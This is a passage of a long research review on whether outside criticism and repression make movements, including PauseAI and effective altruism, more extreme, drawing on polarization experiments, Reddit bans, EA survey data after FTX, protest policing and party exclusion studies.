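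The theory predicts a group's norm, the position that best represents it, by comparing two distances. Each member's average distance from the rivals is divided by their average distance from the other members, and the position with the highest ratio is the norm. Suppose three members rate the danger of AI at 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and their rivals all rate it at 10. The member at 70 is 60 points from the rivals and 10 from the other members, for a ratio of 6. The member at 80 is 70 points from the rivals but an average of 15 from the other members, for a ratio of about 4.7, so the norm is 70. If the rivals are at 55 instead, the ratio is 1.5 for the member at 70 and about 1.7 for the member at 80, so the norm moves to 80.

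A rival with similar views should therefore make a group more extreme than a rival with very different views would. If so, criticism from moderate AI safety researchers could push PauseAI further toward extreme positions than criticism from accelerationists would, because accelerationists' views are so different that anyone in PauseAI is already easy to distinguish from them.

If knowing a rival group's position makes a group more extreme, that would be the most direct link between outside criticism and group polarization, but the evidence is mixed. Hogg and colleagues told participants that a rival group favored a risky or a cautious choice, and this affected what the participants preferred. In a later experiment by other researchers, groups discussed similar choices, and those told where a rival group stood polarized no more than those that weren't told. Participants seldom thought about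 rivals unprompted, and thinking about them was unrelated to how far a group shifted.

Hearing that some other students prefer a safer bet is much milder than reading that one's friends are a cult, so these results don't rule out that real hostility has a stronger effect. But they suggest that the existence of an opposing camp isn't enough by itself.

### The Colorado experiment

The best-known test with ordinary citizens took place in Colorado in 2005. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes how 63 people met to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and talked only to people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

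*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that the spread of opinion within the groups also shrank, even when participants gave their opinions anonymously. That counts against the idea that people were only going along with the group in public. An ordinary conversation, without an outside critic, had hardened these groups by two of the four measures of hardening, extremity and spread.

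The experiment was small. The 63 participants met in about ten groups, and because members of a group influence one another, the results are closer to ten independent observations than to 63. The groups also had no moderator or balanced briefing. Schkade and colleagues themselves suggested that outside administrators or independent information might dampen the effect.

### Like-minded groups that did not polarize

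Researchers in Finland tested that possibility in 2012. They surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku about immigration, excluded those with moderate views, and randomly assigned opponents and supporters to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 people who came heard a factual briefing that avoided the most contested topics, then talked for about four hours, including lunch. A trained moderator read out rules asking them to respect other opinions and give reasons for their own.

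The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 14, with higher scores meaning friendlier to immigration. Opponents in like-minded groups started at 5.05. Their score rose by 0.67 on the day of the discussion and had reached 6.15 three weeks later, although polarization should have lowered it. By then, 11 of these 42 people had moved to the pro-immigration side. Opponents in mixed groups moved further in the same direction, by 1.8 points. Supporters in like-minded groups did polarize, but only slightly.

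This result is weaker evidence against group polarization than it looks, because of what happened in the control group, whose members filled in the surveys but never met. Opponents in that group also became friendlier to immigration, by 0.49 points, perhaps because people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. So discussion may explain only about 0.2 of the 0.67 points that like-minded opponents moved on the day. Supporters in the control group became 0.51 points less friendly, so compared with them, the supporters who talked among themselves polarized more than their raw scores suggest. The rules and the briefing apparently stopped opponents from polarizing, but may not have stopped supporters.

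Learning also seems to have mattered. Among supporters in like-minded groups, only those who learned little during the day became more extreme. Personality and background seem to have mattered less. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that people who became more extreme in a Finnish experiment on immigration didn't differ in their social, cognitive or emotional profiles from those who became more moderate.

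All the discussion groups in Turku had rules, so the experiment couldn't show what effect the rules had. In a second Finnish experiment, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland with people who agreed with them. Some groups had rules and a facilitator, and others had neither. The groups without them tended to polarize, and the rules reduced the effect.

Deliberative polls are weak evidence of how a movement's members would behave among themselves, because the organizers bring together people with different opinions. A random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, receives balanced information, talks in moderated groups and then answers the same questions again. Participants usually don't polarize, and they learn facts that favor the other side, so the polls are often cited as further evidence that discussion moderates people. But a mix of opinions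 is enough to produce moderation on its own, as the evenly split groups of undergraduates showed.

### Talking online

Movements like e/acc and the rationalists do most of their talking online. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues report an experiment with 23,377 Americans around the 2020 election. For three months, they cut the content some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on those users' political attitudes. But about two-thirds of that content remained, and scrolling through a feed is not much like discussing things with friends.

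In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola found like-minded groups that became less extreme. They put Republicans with Republicans and Democrats with Democrats in online networks and asked them factual questions on divisive subjects. After people saw their peers' numerical answers and had a chance to revise their own, their estimates became more accurate and the two parties' estimates moved closer together. But participants exchanged numbers instead of arguments, and every question had a right answer, unlike most of what movements argue about.

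*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested the mechanisms on simulated people. Each agent followed instructions based on a theory, such as to agree more readily with arguments it had not heard before. Only pressure to conform had a clear effect, reducing the groups' shift by 0.23 points. Instructions to care more about the topic moved the result in the opposite direction from the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with Moscovici and Zavalloni's view of involvement. This is weak evidence about people, because simulated agents don't risk losing friends.

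### Which conditions matter

The mix of opinions in a group probably matters most. Groups moderate when the two sides are evenly matched and often become more extreme when nearly everyone agrees. Rules and balanced information can weaken or cancel the shift among like-minded people. A shared identity probably strengthens it, although there is less experimental evidence on this. The Finns in Turku were strangers, and nobody told them that their group was like-minded, so they had little chance to develop solidarity. Members of a movement, by contrast, know who agrees with them, and many are friends.

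Isolation makes this worse. Sunstein (2009) argues that when a group is cut off from others, its members can discredit whatever outsiders know or think, so nothing stops them from growing more extreme as they keep talking. Outside criticism could interrupt this by supplying the missing arguments, but people distrust outsiders who criticize their group and may dismiss what they say.

The four people ended up with eight arguments for a pause and two against, a balance of +6. A critic then publishes three good new arguments against a pause. If the four give these full weight, their balance falls to +3. If they dismiss the critic as hostile, it stays at +6. If they accept all three arguments as relevant but spend the evening thinking up four rebuttals, and count each rebuttal as another argument on their side, they have twelve for and five against. Their balance is now +7, and they are a little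 surer than they were before the criticism. One member willing to point out flaws in the rebuttals could prevent this, though the group may no longer have one.

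## Who leaves and who stays when a movement is attacked?

An attack makes it less pleasant to belong to a movement. Members may have to defend it at work or explain it to worried parents, and those who were only half convinced have the least reason to bother. If they quit, the movement's average view can become more extreme, and the movement may lose the people most likely to point out a bad argument. Attacks do seem to drive off the less committed, but they aren't always the moderates, and there is only weak evidence that departures hardened effective altruism after its worst scandal.

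### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in a 1970 book that people who think an organization is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice because the people who would complain most are often the first to leave.

Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways performed badly even though they had to compete with trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells his explanation that the customers with the most reason to complain, businesses that shipped cargo, had quickly switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidized the railways, so the managers didn't much mind losing the revenue. Public schools can suffer in the same way. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the administrators may be alarmed, but they also lose the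 parents who would have pressed them to improve.

Like the railways, a movement that gets most of its money from a few large donors can lose many ordinary members without running short of cash, so its leaders may not notice that their best critics have gone. Loyalty, Hirschman's third idea, can delay their departure, because people who feel attached to an organization tend to complain for longer before they leave.

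Hirschman was writing about organizations that get worse, but an attack can drive members out of a movement that hasn't changed, either by convincing them that it was always bad or by making it embarrassing to be associated with it.

### Evaporative cooling

Some cults become more fanatical after a failed prophecy or a scandal. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggested that a group could become more fanatical even if none of its members did. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given away their property because they expect a flying saucer can't bear to admit that they were wrong, so they believe more strongly.

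The name "evaporative cooling" comes from physics. Researchers can cool a gas by trapping its atoms behind a barrier that only the fastest can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average amount of energy, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. In a cult, the skeptics escape, and the others lose their restraining influence. One commenter on the essay pointed out that "evaporative heating" would be a better name, because in human groups the cooler heads leave.

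When moderates leave a movement, the average view among the remaining members becomes more extreme, even if nobody changes their mind. Their exit can also set off group polarization, because undecided members then hear arguments from only one side and some may be persuaded.

Yudkowsky gives two examples. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her long affair with Nathaniel Branden, a leading figure in the movement, many of them followed him into a looser version of her philosophy. The most devoted stayed, along with some of the undecided. The other example is a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. A few social democrats insulted every libertarian on the list, most of the libertarians quit, and the list's politics moved to the left.

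Both examples are anecdotes, with no data on how many people left, who they were, or what they believed. The pattern the essay is meant to explain may also be less common than assumed. Vaughan Bell reported in Slate in 2011 that later studies of failed prophecies found no group that responded by zealously seeking new members, and that most groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs.

In the essay, Yudkowsky advises groups to tolerate dissenters well past the point where expelling them seems justified. If a group expels its oddest member, someone else becomes the oddest. An articulate contrarian who disagrees with everything also makes milder disagreement look normal. But he concedes that exclusion has its uses, since a technical mailing list gets little done if its members have to keep explaining the basics.

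### A hundred members

Suppose a movement has 100 members who each hold its central belief with a strength from 0 to 10. After a wave of bad publicity, 36 leave, mostly the least convinced.

| Strength of belief | Members before | Members who leave | Members after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 7 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 9 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Average strength | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

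The average rises from 6.4 to 7.0, and the share of members at 9 rises from 20% to 31%, even though there are still 20 people at 9 and nobody has changed their mind.

How far the average moves depends on how many people leave and how different they are from the rest. The change equals the number who leave divided by the number who stay, multiplied by the gap between the old average and the leavers' average. Here that is 36/64 × (6.4 − 5.33), or 0.6. If the same number had left, but in equal proportions from all three groups, the gap would have been zero and the average would have stayed at 6.4. A fall in membership is therefore not by itself evidence of hardening.

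The exits also shift voting power. Before them, half the members were at 5, enough to block any proposal that needed a majority. Afterward, 69% are at 7 or 9 and can outvote the rest. The movement is now more extreme, but its members disagree about as much as before, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 both times, because the departures left groups of equal size at the two ends.

A movement can also become more moderate when people leave. If the 20 members at 9 had left instead, perhaps to start a more radical group, the average would have fallen to 5.75. According to another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Anders Sandberg said in the 1990s that the Vikings' descendants in Sweden are so nice because the fiercest Vikings went abroad.

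The departures an attack causes harden a movement's views only if the people who leave are milder than those who stay. That is plausible when more committed members hold more extreme views, as in effective altruism, where more engaged members rate AI risk higher. In other movements, the most committed members may be patient organizers, and the loudest radicals may be newcomers who soon lose interest.

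### Two communities that Reddit shut out

When a platform bans or restricts a whole community, researchers can see who stays, because members have to make an effort to follow it elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two forums on Reddit. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who think their looks condemn them to loneliness. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting there on February 26, 2020. Each community's leaders had a standalone website ready or quickly made one, and encouraged members to move there.

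The researchers gathered more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each action. For each daily figure, they fitted one straight line to the days before and another to the days after. They left out the 15 days on either side of the action because many people were creating new accounts around the move. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines on the day of the action. These are the approximate levels of the lines on that day.

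| Per day | r/The_Donald, before | r/The_Donald, after | r/Incels, before | r/Incels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |
| Active users | 7,600 | 2,800 | 960 | 180 |
| Posts | 26,700 | 12,200 | 4,800 | 2,200 |

The Trump supporter and incel communities both shrank sharply, and the incels almost stopped attracting new people. Yet posts per active user rose by 31% among the Trump supporters and by 123% among the incels. This increase alone does not show that Reddit had energized them.

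To check, the researchers looked for people who used the same username before and after the move, and found 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit. In the 120 days before the move, the Trump supporters had averaged 127 posts, compared with 37 for their forum as a whole, and the incels had averaged 320, compared with 20. After the move, the Trump supporters typically posted about 43% less and the incels about 31% less, so they were, if anything, losing interest. Activity per person rose because the casual users hadn't followed.

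Whether people left depended on how committed they were. The two communities differed in whether people also became more hostile. The researchers used Google software to score how rude or disrespectful posts were, looking at posts that mentioned each community's favorite targets, such as Democrats and leftists for the Trump supporters. Among the Trump supporters, the share of these posts that counted as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average.

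Selective exit could explain part of that jump if the politer members stayed behind on Reddit, but at least some of the hardening happened within individuals. Among people who kept their usernames, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32%, and they used words like "we" 20% more and words like "they" 8% more. The 32% describes the ruder members, because it includes only people who wrote at least one toxic post both before and after the move. The total amount of abuse probably still fell, because there were far fewer posts. Even if the toxic share had risen by 42% across all posts, the number of toxic posts would have dropped by about a third.

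Among the incels, the toxic share rose by about 10%, which was not statistically significant. Words expressing hostility also became about 10% more common, and that increase was significant, but most other measures barely changed or fell.

Nobody has established why the two communities differed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the Trump supporters became ruder because Reddit's moderation no longer restrained them, but the incels had also escaped that moderation, so this can't explain the difference by itself. The Trump supporters may have been holding back for longer. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald, a kind of official warning, eight months before it restricted posting there, whereas r/Incels went from quarantine to ban in two weeks. News events may also have contributed. The Trump supporters moved during an election year, and the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 brought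 a burst of activity, although the main results held when the researchers left out the period after it. The difference may also be smaller than it appears, because 286 people are too few to reveal a moderate change.

Neither community in the study is a technology movement, and a ban is harsher than anything most effective altruists or accelerationists have faced. The study's most useful lesson for them is probably that posts per user can be misleading. Someone who looked only at that figure on the new websites would have thought both communities had become more active, even though most members had left and the rest were posting less.

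### Effective altruism after FTX

Effective altruists faced a different kind of shock when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt on November 11, 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known supporters, and the FTX Foundation had been expected to become one of the movement's largest funders. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse brought stigma from outside, but also a betrayal by one of the movement's own and a sudden loss of money, so what followed cannot be attributed to outside criticism alone.

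The 2022 EA Survey was already under way when the news broke, so its researchers could compare answers from before and after. They added questions about FTX, which 1,312 people answered. About a year later, they ran a follow-up survey with 398 respondents, only some of whom they could match to the earlier one. All the surveys included a 1-to-10 rating of satisfaction with the community.

| Survey | Average satisfaction |
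|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2022, after the collapse | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

Satisfaction fell, kept falling for at least a while, and had mostly recovered by the 2024 survey. The difference between 2020 and 2024 is small enough to be chance. People's recollections suggest a larger initial drop. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction after the collapse and, from memory, just before it, 43% gave a lower score for afterward and 4% gave a higher one. The average drop was about half a point out of 10. That is larger than it sounds, because very dissatisfied people seldom fill in a movement's surveys, so nearly all the scores fall in the upper part of the scale.

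The scandal damaged trust in the movement's institutions more than belief in its ideas. In December 2022, 58% of respondents said the crisis had made them concerned about the organizations that run the community, and 31% had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders, while 25% said it had made them concerned about the movement's principles or philosophy. Many effective altruists did roughly the opposite of Trump's supporters in the experiments, who changed their beliefs but stayed loyal.

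A year later, 39% of respondents said they had become at least slightly less engaged over the previous year, 29% said they had become more engaged, and 31% reported no change. Only about 4% had stopped working on all EA projects, and about 3% had stopped donating to them.

The most common change, made by some 31%, was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Some 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time. Most of the other changes were concentrated among dissatisfied people, but satisfied members also dropped the name, which suggests that many of them were avoiding stigma and had not lost faith. A researcher who counted only people who use the label would have recorded many of them as having left.

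### Did the reformers leave?

Hirschman's worry applies most directly to the people who wanted the movement to change. In December 2022, 39% of respondents agreed that the EA community should look very different because of the crisis, and 42% disagreed. Mildly engaged members favored reform more than highly engaged ones, averaging about 4.2 compared with about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint.

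People who gave more priority to causes such as global poverty were also more likely to want a very different community and to say that the crisis had made them less inclined to associate with EA. Members most focused on the long-term future leaned the other way on both questions. One reader of the results predicted that, unless the movement reformed, it would become more hardcore and more focused on the long-term future. Selective exit would have that effect if the people who wanted reform gave up and left.

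The effect may not have been large. Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest difference, and the question didn't distinguish between kinds of change. Highly engaged members were also more worried than others about the movement's leaders and central organizations, so they were not simply defending the establishment. Support for reform remained strong a year later, when about 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX and 26% did not.

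The 2024 survey allows a rough test of the prediction. If people focused on global poverty had left in large numbers, those who remained should have agreed more strongly that the long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Instead, average agreement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024. Respondents gave AI risk a higher priority, as the prediction implies, but they did the same for animal welfare. ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX collapsed, so news about AI could alone explain the increased concern about it.

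The researchers tested one suspected case of selective exit more directly. The share of respondents who called themselves left-wing fell between 2022 and 2024, and a reader suggested that many of them had quit over the scandals. The researchers then looked for the same people in both surveys. They could not find 77% of the left-wing respondents from 2022 in the later data, compared with 73% of the center-left and 74% of the centrists, so left-wingers were only slightly more likely to disappear. Among the 228 they did find, 27% now called themselves center-left. Much of the change seems to have come from people who stayed and described their politics differently.

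People on the right and center-right disappeared from the data more often, at about 85%, but there were only 79 of them to begin with. Someone who disappeared may have skipped the survey or used another email address, so these rates don't show how many people left the movement.

### The people who don't answer

Every result so far comes from people who were still interested enough to fill in a survey about effective altruism. In 2024, 86% of respondents expected to be involved in three years' time, about the same as in 2022. But people who had recently quit in disgust were unlikely to respond.

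Departures can make a community look happier. If 100 members have an average satisfaction of 7.2 and the 10 unhappiest, who average 4, all leave, the average among the other 90 rises to about 7.6, although none of them is any happier. The number of EA Survey respondents fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024, a large enough drop to have had this effect. Newcomers can also raise the average. People who first got involved in 2024 gave the community an average rating of 7.55, compared with 6.25 from those who joined before 2010. Some of the recovery in 2024 may therefore reflect a change in who answered the survey.

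The longest-serving members are the least satisfied, which suggests that unhappy members have not been leaving in large numbers for years. If they had, the members who stayed longest should be the most satisfied. But the earliest members may always have been harder to please, and surveys from a single year can't rule that out.

Following the same people from one survey to the next helps with some of these problems. Among respondents who could be matched between late 2022 and the survey a year later, satisfaction fell by 0.41 points, compared with 0.22 for respondents as a whole. Matching removes the effect of newcomers, but it still omits anyone who left and stopped answering. Asking people to recall their earlier satisfaction is a poor substitute for matching. The matched respondents recalled their satisfaction shortly after the collapse as 6.9, but they had rated it 7.4 at the time. Either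 they misremembered, or they were thinking of a low point some weeks later, when more had come out.

Counts of what people do can include some of those whom surveys miss. The EA Newsletter was gaining about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month from December 2022 to early September 2023. EA Funds, which distributes money to projects, had about 20% fewer monthly donors in September 2023 than a year earlier. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70%. The drop in pledges concerns people who never joined, and stigma can put off recruits as well as drive out members. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building Sustainable Momentum*, engagement with the Centre's programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew again in 2025.

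These counts are weak evidence about whether the people who left were moderates. The newsletter's figures are net, so its readership may have shrunk because more people unsubscribed or because fewer new subscribers replaced the usual number who leave. After losing FTX's money, the movement could also afford less outreach, which would have reduced new subscriptions even if nobody had come to think worse of effective altruism.

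## When have attacked political and religious movements radicalized, and when have they moderated?

Attacks have most often radicalized movements when the authorities punished peaceful members along with violent ones and left the movement no lawful way to achieve its goals. Movements have moderated more often when they could gain something by it, such as a share of power. Both patterns have exceptions, and many attacked movements simply shrank. Most of the evidence concerns police, courts and rival parties, which can do far more to a movement than written criticism can.

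### Policing in Italy and West Germany

Students and workers began large protests in Italy in the late 1960s, and students revolted in West Germany at about the same time. In both countries, a few of the protesters later went underground and killed people. The Italian sociologist Donatella della Porta compared the two countries in *Social movements, political violence, and the state* (1995). Her chapter on the police, *Violence and the political system*, notes that people often blame the terrorism in both countries on political systems that shut protesters out. Most protesters never meet a minister, but they meet police at every march and judge from how the police behave whether the state will listen to them.

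About 100 Italian protesters died in clashes with the police in the 1940s and 1950s. After a calmer period, the police again used harsh methods against new protests. In December 1969, neo-fascists bombed a bank in Milan's Piazza Fontana, and it later emerged that the Italian intelligence service had helped protect the bombers. Many on the left concluded that the state was an accomplice to murder. Protesters who had carried sticks and stones to fend off baton charges moved on to Molotov cocktails, and by 1977 both sides were using guns.

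In June 1967, a police officer in West Berlin shot and killed Benno Ohnesorg, a student at a protest, and an underground group later named itself after the date of the shooting. But a government led by the Social Democrats took office in 1969 and soon gave an amnesty to people who had committed minor offenses at protests, and many student activists joined the party. From 1972, though, the government kept suspected radicals out of public jobs. Over the following years, political violence killed several dozen people in West Germany and several hundred in Italy.

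This contrast fits the idea that harsh policing and closed politics increase violence. But Italy also had a large neo-fascist movement whose members fought leftists in the streets almost daily, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the police caused.

*On Violence and Repression* (Della Porta, 2014) describes two ways repression can radicalize a movement. Repression can scare moderates into going home, which leaves the protests to the radicals, another case of selective exit. It can also turn moderates into radicals, especially when the police punish people indiscriminately, because more people then feel that they or their friends have suffered an injustice.

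Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, of whom 20 are violent, and the police arrest 100 at random. They will catch about 2 violent members and 98 peaceful ones. If one in ten of those peaceful members comes out of jail willing to use violence, the movement has lost 2 violent members and gained about 10. The arrests reduce the number of violent members only if fewer than about 2% of the peaceful prisoners turn violent. If the police instead arrest 10 people, all of them violent, they halve the number of violent members. The example leaves out friends angered by the arrests and people scared into staying home.

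Egypt in the 1990s is an extreme case. The government had closed off peaceful opposition, and it arrested, tortured and killed Islamists along with relatives and bystanders. Some men came under suspicion just for how they trimmed their beards and moustaches. The conflict killed 1,442 people between 1992 and 1997, compared with 120 in the two decades before 1990.

Spain is harder to explain. The Basque separatist group ETA became more violent while the country was becoming a democracy after Francisco Franco's death in 1975, just as Basques were gaining lawful ways to seek self-government. Della Porta argues that the opening was slow and inconsistent. Police killed 36 people in street confrontations between 1975 and 1979, and the government left ETA prisoners out of its pardons in 1975 and 1976. That explanation may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any new democracy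 keeps some of the old regime's repression.

A movement can also become violent without coming under attack. The Italian far right carried out its worst massacres while part of the state was protecting it. Its militants expected to go unpunished and thought they had a real chance of bringing in an authoritarian government.

Della Porta's cases are good evidence that indiscriminate repression can radicalize people. They can't show how often it does, or how often it leads to nothing worse than resentment, because she studied movements in which some members did go underground. Many of the details also come from former militants' memories, and people who have taken up arms have an obvious reason to say that the police drove them to it.

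### Competition inside a movement

Groups within a movement also compete for members and attention. *Competitive Escalation* (Della Porta, 2013) describes how rivalry between Italy's established unions and new rank-and-file ones intensified conflicts at some factories. Many left-wing groups had marshals to protect their marches from the police and neo-fascists, and the marshals came to specialize in violence. In the mid-1970s, militants organized mass thefts from large stores, which made their groups look bolder than those that handed out leaflets. The militants planned the thefts carefully but made them look spontaneous, and one remembered about fifty working-class families taking part.

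Competition between groups in a movement tends to become more dangerous as a wave of protest dies down. Governments often respond to protest with both concessions and repression, which gives moderates two reasons to stop. *Competitive escalation during protest cycles*, a draft of the same chapter, explains that people on the edge of a movement, who are usually more moderate, drop out before the committed core. The remaining groups then compete for a smaller and more radical audience. A movement can therefore become more violent while it is losing, and its opponents may mistake the violence for a sign of growth.

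Outside pressure can start these disputes by forcing groups to decide how to respond. PauseAI and Stop AI split over whether to break the law. A similar question divided Italian groups, though the tactics PauseAI and Stop AI disagreed about were far milder. The police can also provoke violence by preparing for it. Della Porta's essay *The Policing of Protest in Late Neoliberalism* discusses a study of the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, where officers expected violence, acted on that expectation and helped cause it.

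### Does repression raise or lower dissent?

Case studies can show how repression backfires. Political scientists have compared many countries and years to find out how often it does. *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007) reviews about forty years of this research, which covers repression from spying and bans to torture and mass killing. Researchers consistently find that governments respond to challenges with repression, but they disagree about how repression affects dissent. Some find that it reduces dissent, others that it increases it, and at least one study found no effect. Davenport calls this the "Punishment Puzzle".

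Another result is an inverted U, in which dissent is highest at middling levels of repression. Suppose a government fines protesters, which angers them without frightening them much, so protests grow. If it starts shooting them instead, they are angrier still, but most stay home. If this pattern holds, the same increase in harshness could raise dissent where repression is mild and lower it where repression is already severe.

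Dissent can also change form. Davenport and Loyle, in *The States Must Be Crazy*, cite research in which repression reduced one kind of dissent, usually the violent kind, while another kind increased. Whether repression appears to have worked or backfired can therefore depend on whether a researcher counts riots or peaceful marches. In other studies, repression reduced dissent only after a delay. Police can also weaken a movement by disrupting its meetings and recruitment, and protest counts may not show this for some time.

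The data are also incomplete because many researchers count protests and arrests from newspapers, which tend to ignore small events and reduce their coverage of long ones. The effect of repression may also depend on who hears about it. In a study of Moldova's 2009 protests and of many countries from 2005 to 2016, summarized by PoliSciData, state violence tended to increase support for the opposition where people had independent news, and often reduced it where censorship was heavy.

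Governments sometimes persist with repression when it isn't working. Davenport and Loyle examined records from fifteen American policing organizations about the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group, between 1968 and 1973. Officials wanted to eliminate the group in the long run, and some were on a personal crusade against Black radicals, so they took the failure of repression as a reason for more repression. A movement's critics could make the same mistake by treating every angry reply as further proof that the movement is dangerous.

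The statistics don't justify a general claim that attacks either harden or weaken movements. They are also a poor guide to how effective altruists would react to ridicule, because the studies measure how people act when they risk prison or death.

### Parties that others refused to work with

Political parties offer a closer comparison with stigma, because other parties can shun them without breaking up their meetings. Anti-immigration parties grew across Western Europe from the 1980s. *Being Intolerant of the Intolerant* (van Spanje and van der Brug, 2009) notes that such parties joined governing coalitions in Italy and Austria, while established parties in France and Belgium agreed never to work with them. The French and Belgian approach is called a *cordon sanitaire*, a term for a barrier against disease.

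In an earlier study, Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug tracked ten of these parties over time. Those that other parties treated as normal became more moderate, while the shunned parties mostly stayed as extreme as they were. In a check using experts' left-right ratings, the two groups differed by a little over one point on scales of about ten points. The study suggests that shunning keeps a party from moderating. People who cite it as proof that shunning radicalizes parties are overstating its findings.

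Parties have more reason to moderate when they might join a government. They have to consider which of their demands a partner could accept, and ambitious politicians have a reason to push them toward the center. A party that nobody will work with gains nothing by compromising. People who want to hold office will avoid it or leave, and the members who remain care more about the cause than about a career.

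But *Parties beyond the pale*, which covers 31 anti-immigration parties, finds that size and ideology largely explain which ones other parties shunned. Parties are likely to shun a rival they don't need as a partner, especially if they can persuade voters that its views are unacceptable. Extreme views can therefore cause the shunning. Parties may also accept a rival as a partner because it has already begun to moderate, in which case its later moderation wouldn't be a result of that acceptance.

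*Pariahs or partners?*, a later study of radical right parties' policies on immigration and integration, also found that the excluded parties had changed little. However, it found no evidence that the *cordon sanitaire* was the reason. This weakens the case that exclusion was responsible, but the two studies together leave the question open.

### Does inclusion moderate?

The idea that taking part in ordinary politics moderates radicals is much older than these parties, and some radicals believe it themselves. Many anarchists refuse to vote because they expect the system to absorb anyone who wins office.

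Critics of the idea reply that inclusion can split a party instead of moderating it. Austria's Freedom Party joined the government in 2000, and its share of the vote fell from 27% in 1999 to 10% in 2002. In 2005, Jörg Haider and the party's ministers, whom inclusion had moderated, left to found a new party and stayed in the government. The Freedom Party went into opposition under Heinz-Christian Strache and campaigned harder against immigration and Islam.

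Inclusion also moderates some parties more than others. The political scientist Jillian Schwedler compared Islamist parties in Jordan and Yemen, both of which had taken part in elections and government. Only the Jordanian party became clearly more moderate. In Schwedler's account, access to power gave its members an occasion to debate whether democratic politics was compatible with their religion, but didn't settle the question. They came to accept democratic politics for reasons they worked out among themselves.

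It also matters whether a movement has moderated its language, tactics, goals or beliefs. A party can soften its language to attract voters while its members keep the same beliefs, and it can give up violence without giving up any of its goals. For a movement like PauseAI, a legislative hearing might make lawful tactics more attractive without making anyone less worried about AI.

### Deviance amplification

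Outside hostility and a group's withdrawal can reinforce each other, a process sociologists call deviance amplification. The British criminologist Leslie Wilkins described it in 1964, and others later applied the idea to religious groups. When people treat a slightly unusual group with suspicion, its members spend less time with outsiders, so they hear fewer ordinary opinions and become more unusual. Outsiders notice the change, feel their suspicion was justified, and become more hostile.

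Whether this process escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose neighbors direct 8 units of hostility at a group, and each side responds with half as much as it receives. The group withdraws by 4 units, the neighbors add 2 units of hostility, the group withdraws by 1 more, and the dispute soon fades. If each side instead responds with one and a half times what it receives, the group withdraws by 12 units, the neighbors add 18 units of hostility, and the group withdraws by 27 more. In general, the dispute fades if the product of the two response rates is less than 1 and escalates if it is more than 1. A calm response by one side can therefore stop the escalation, even if the other side overreacts.

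The sociologist Roy Wallis used the idea to explain how Scientology developed in the 1960s. American officials raided its Washington church in 1963, and the Australian state of Victoria banned its practice in 1965. In the same years, Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, introduced harsher internal discipline and had members cut ties with people who opposed it. In 1968, after Britain had stopped foreigners from coming to study Scientology, Hubbard announced an end to some of the harshest rules, partly because they were causing bad publicity.

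The same kind of pressure came before both the hardening and the apparent softening. The softening may have been superficial, because American courts later convicted eleven Scientologists over a scheme to steal files from government offices in the 1970s. Deviance amplification is much more useful for describing how a conflict grew than for predicting which conflicts will grow. It can also make outsiders seem more responsible than they were, since a leader may want members to cut off their families regardless of what outsiders do.

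### Waco and Jonestown

The siege near Waco, Texas, is the best-known case in which outside pressure seems to have made a religious group more dangerous. The Branch Davidians, followers of David Koresh, expected the forces of a corrupt world to attack them before the end of time. On February 28, 1993, federal agents who suspected them of having illegal weapons raided their home. Four agents and six Davidians died that day. The raid looked to the Davidians like the start of what the Bible had predicted.

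During the 51-day siege that followed, FBI negotiators persuaded people to come out while other FBI officers increased the pressure on those inside. These efforts worked against each other. On March 21, seven adults left, and that night the FBI began blasting music at the building. Koresh's followers could easily conclude that cooperation would bring more punishment. Thirty-five people had come out by March 23, and almost nobody left after that. On April 19, the FBI pumped tear gas into the building, a fire broke out, and 76 people died, including more than 20 children.

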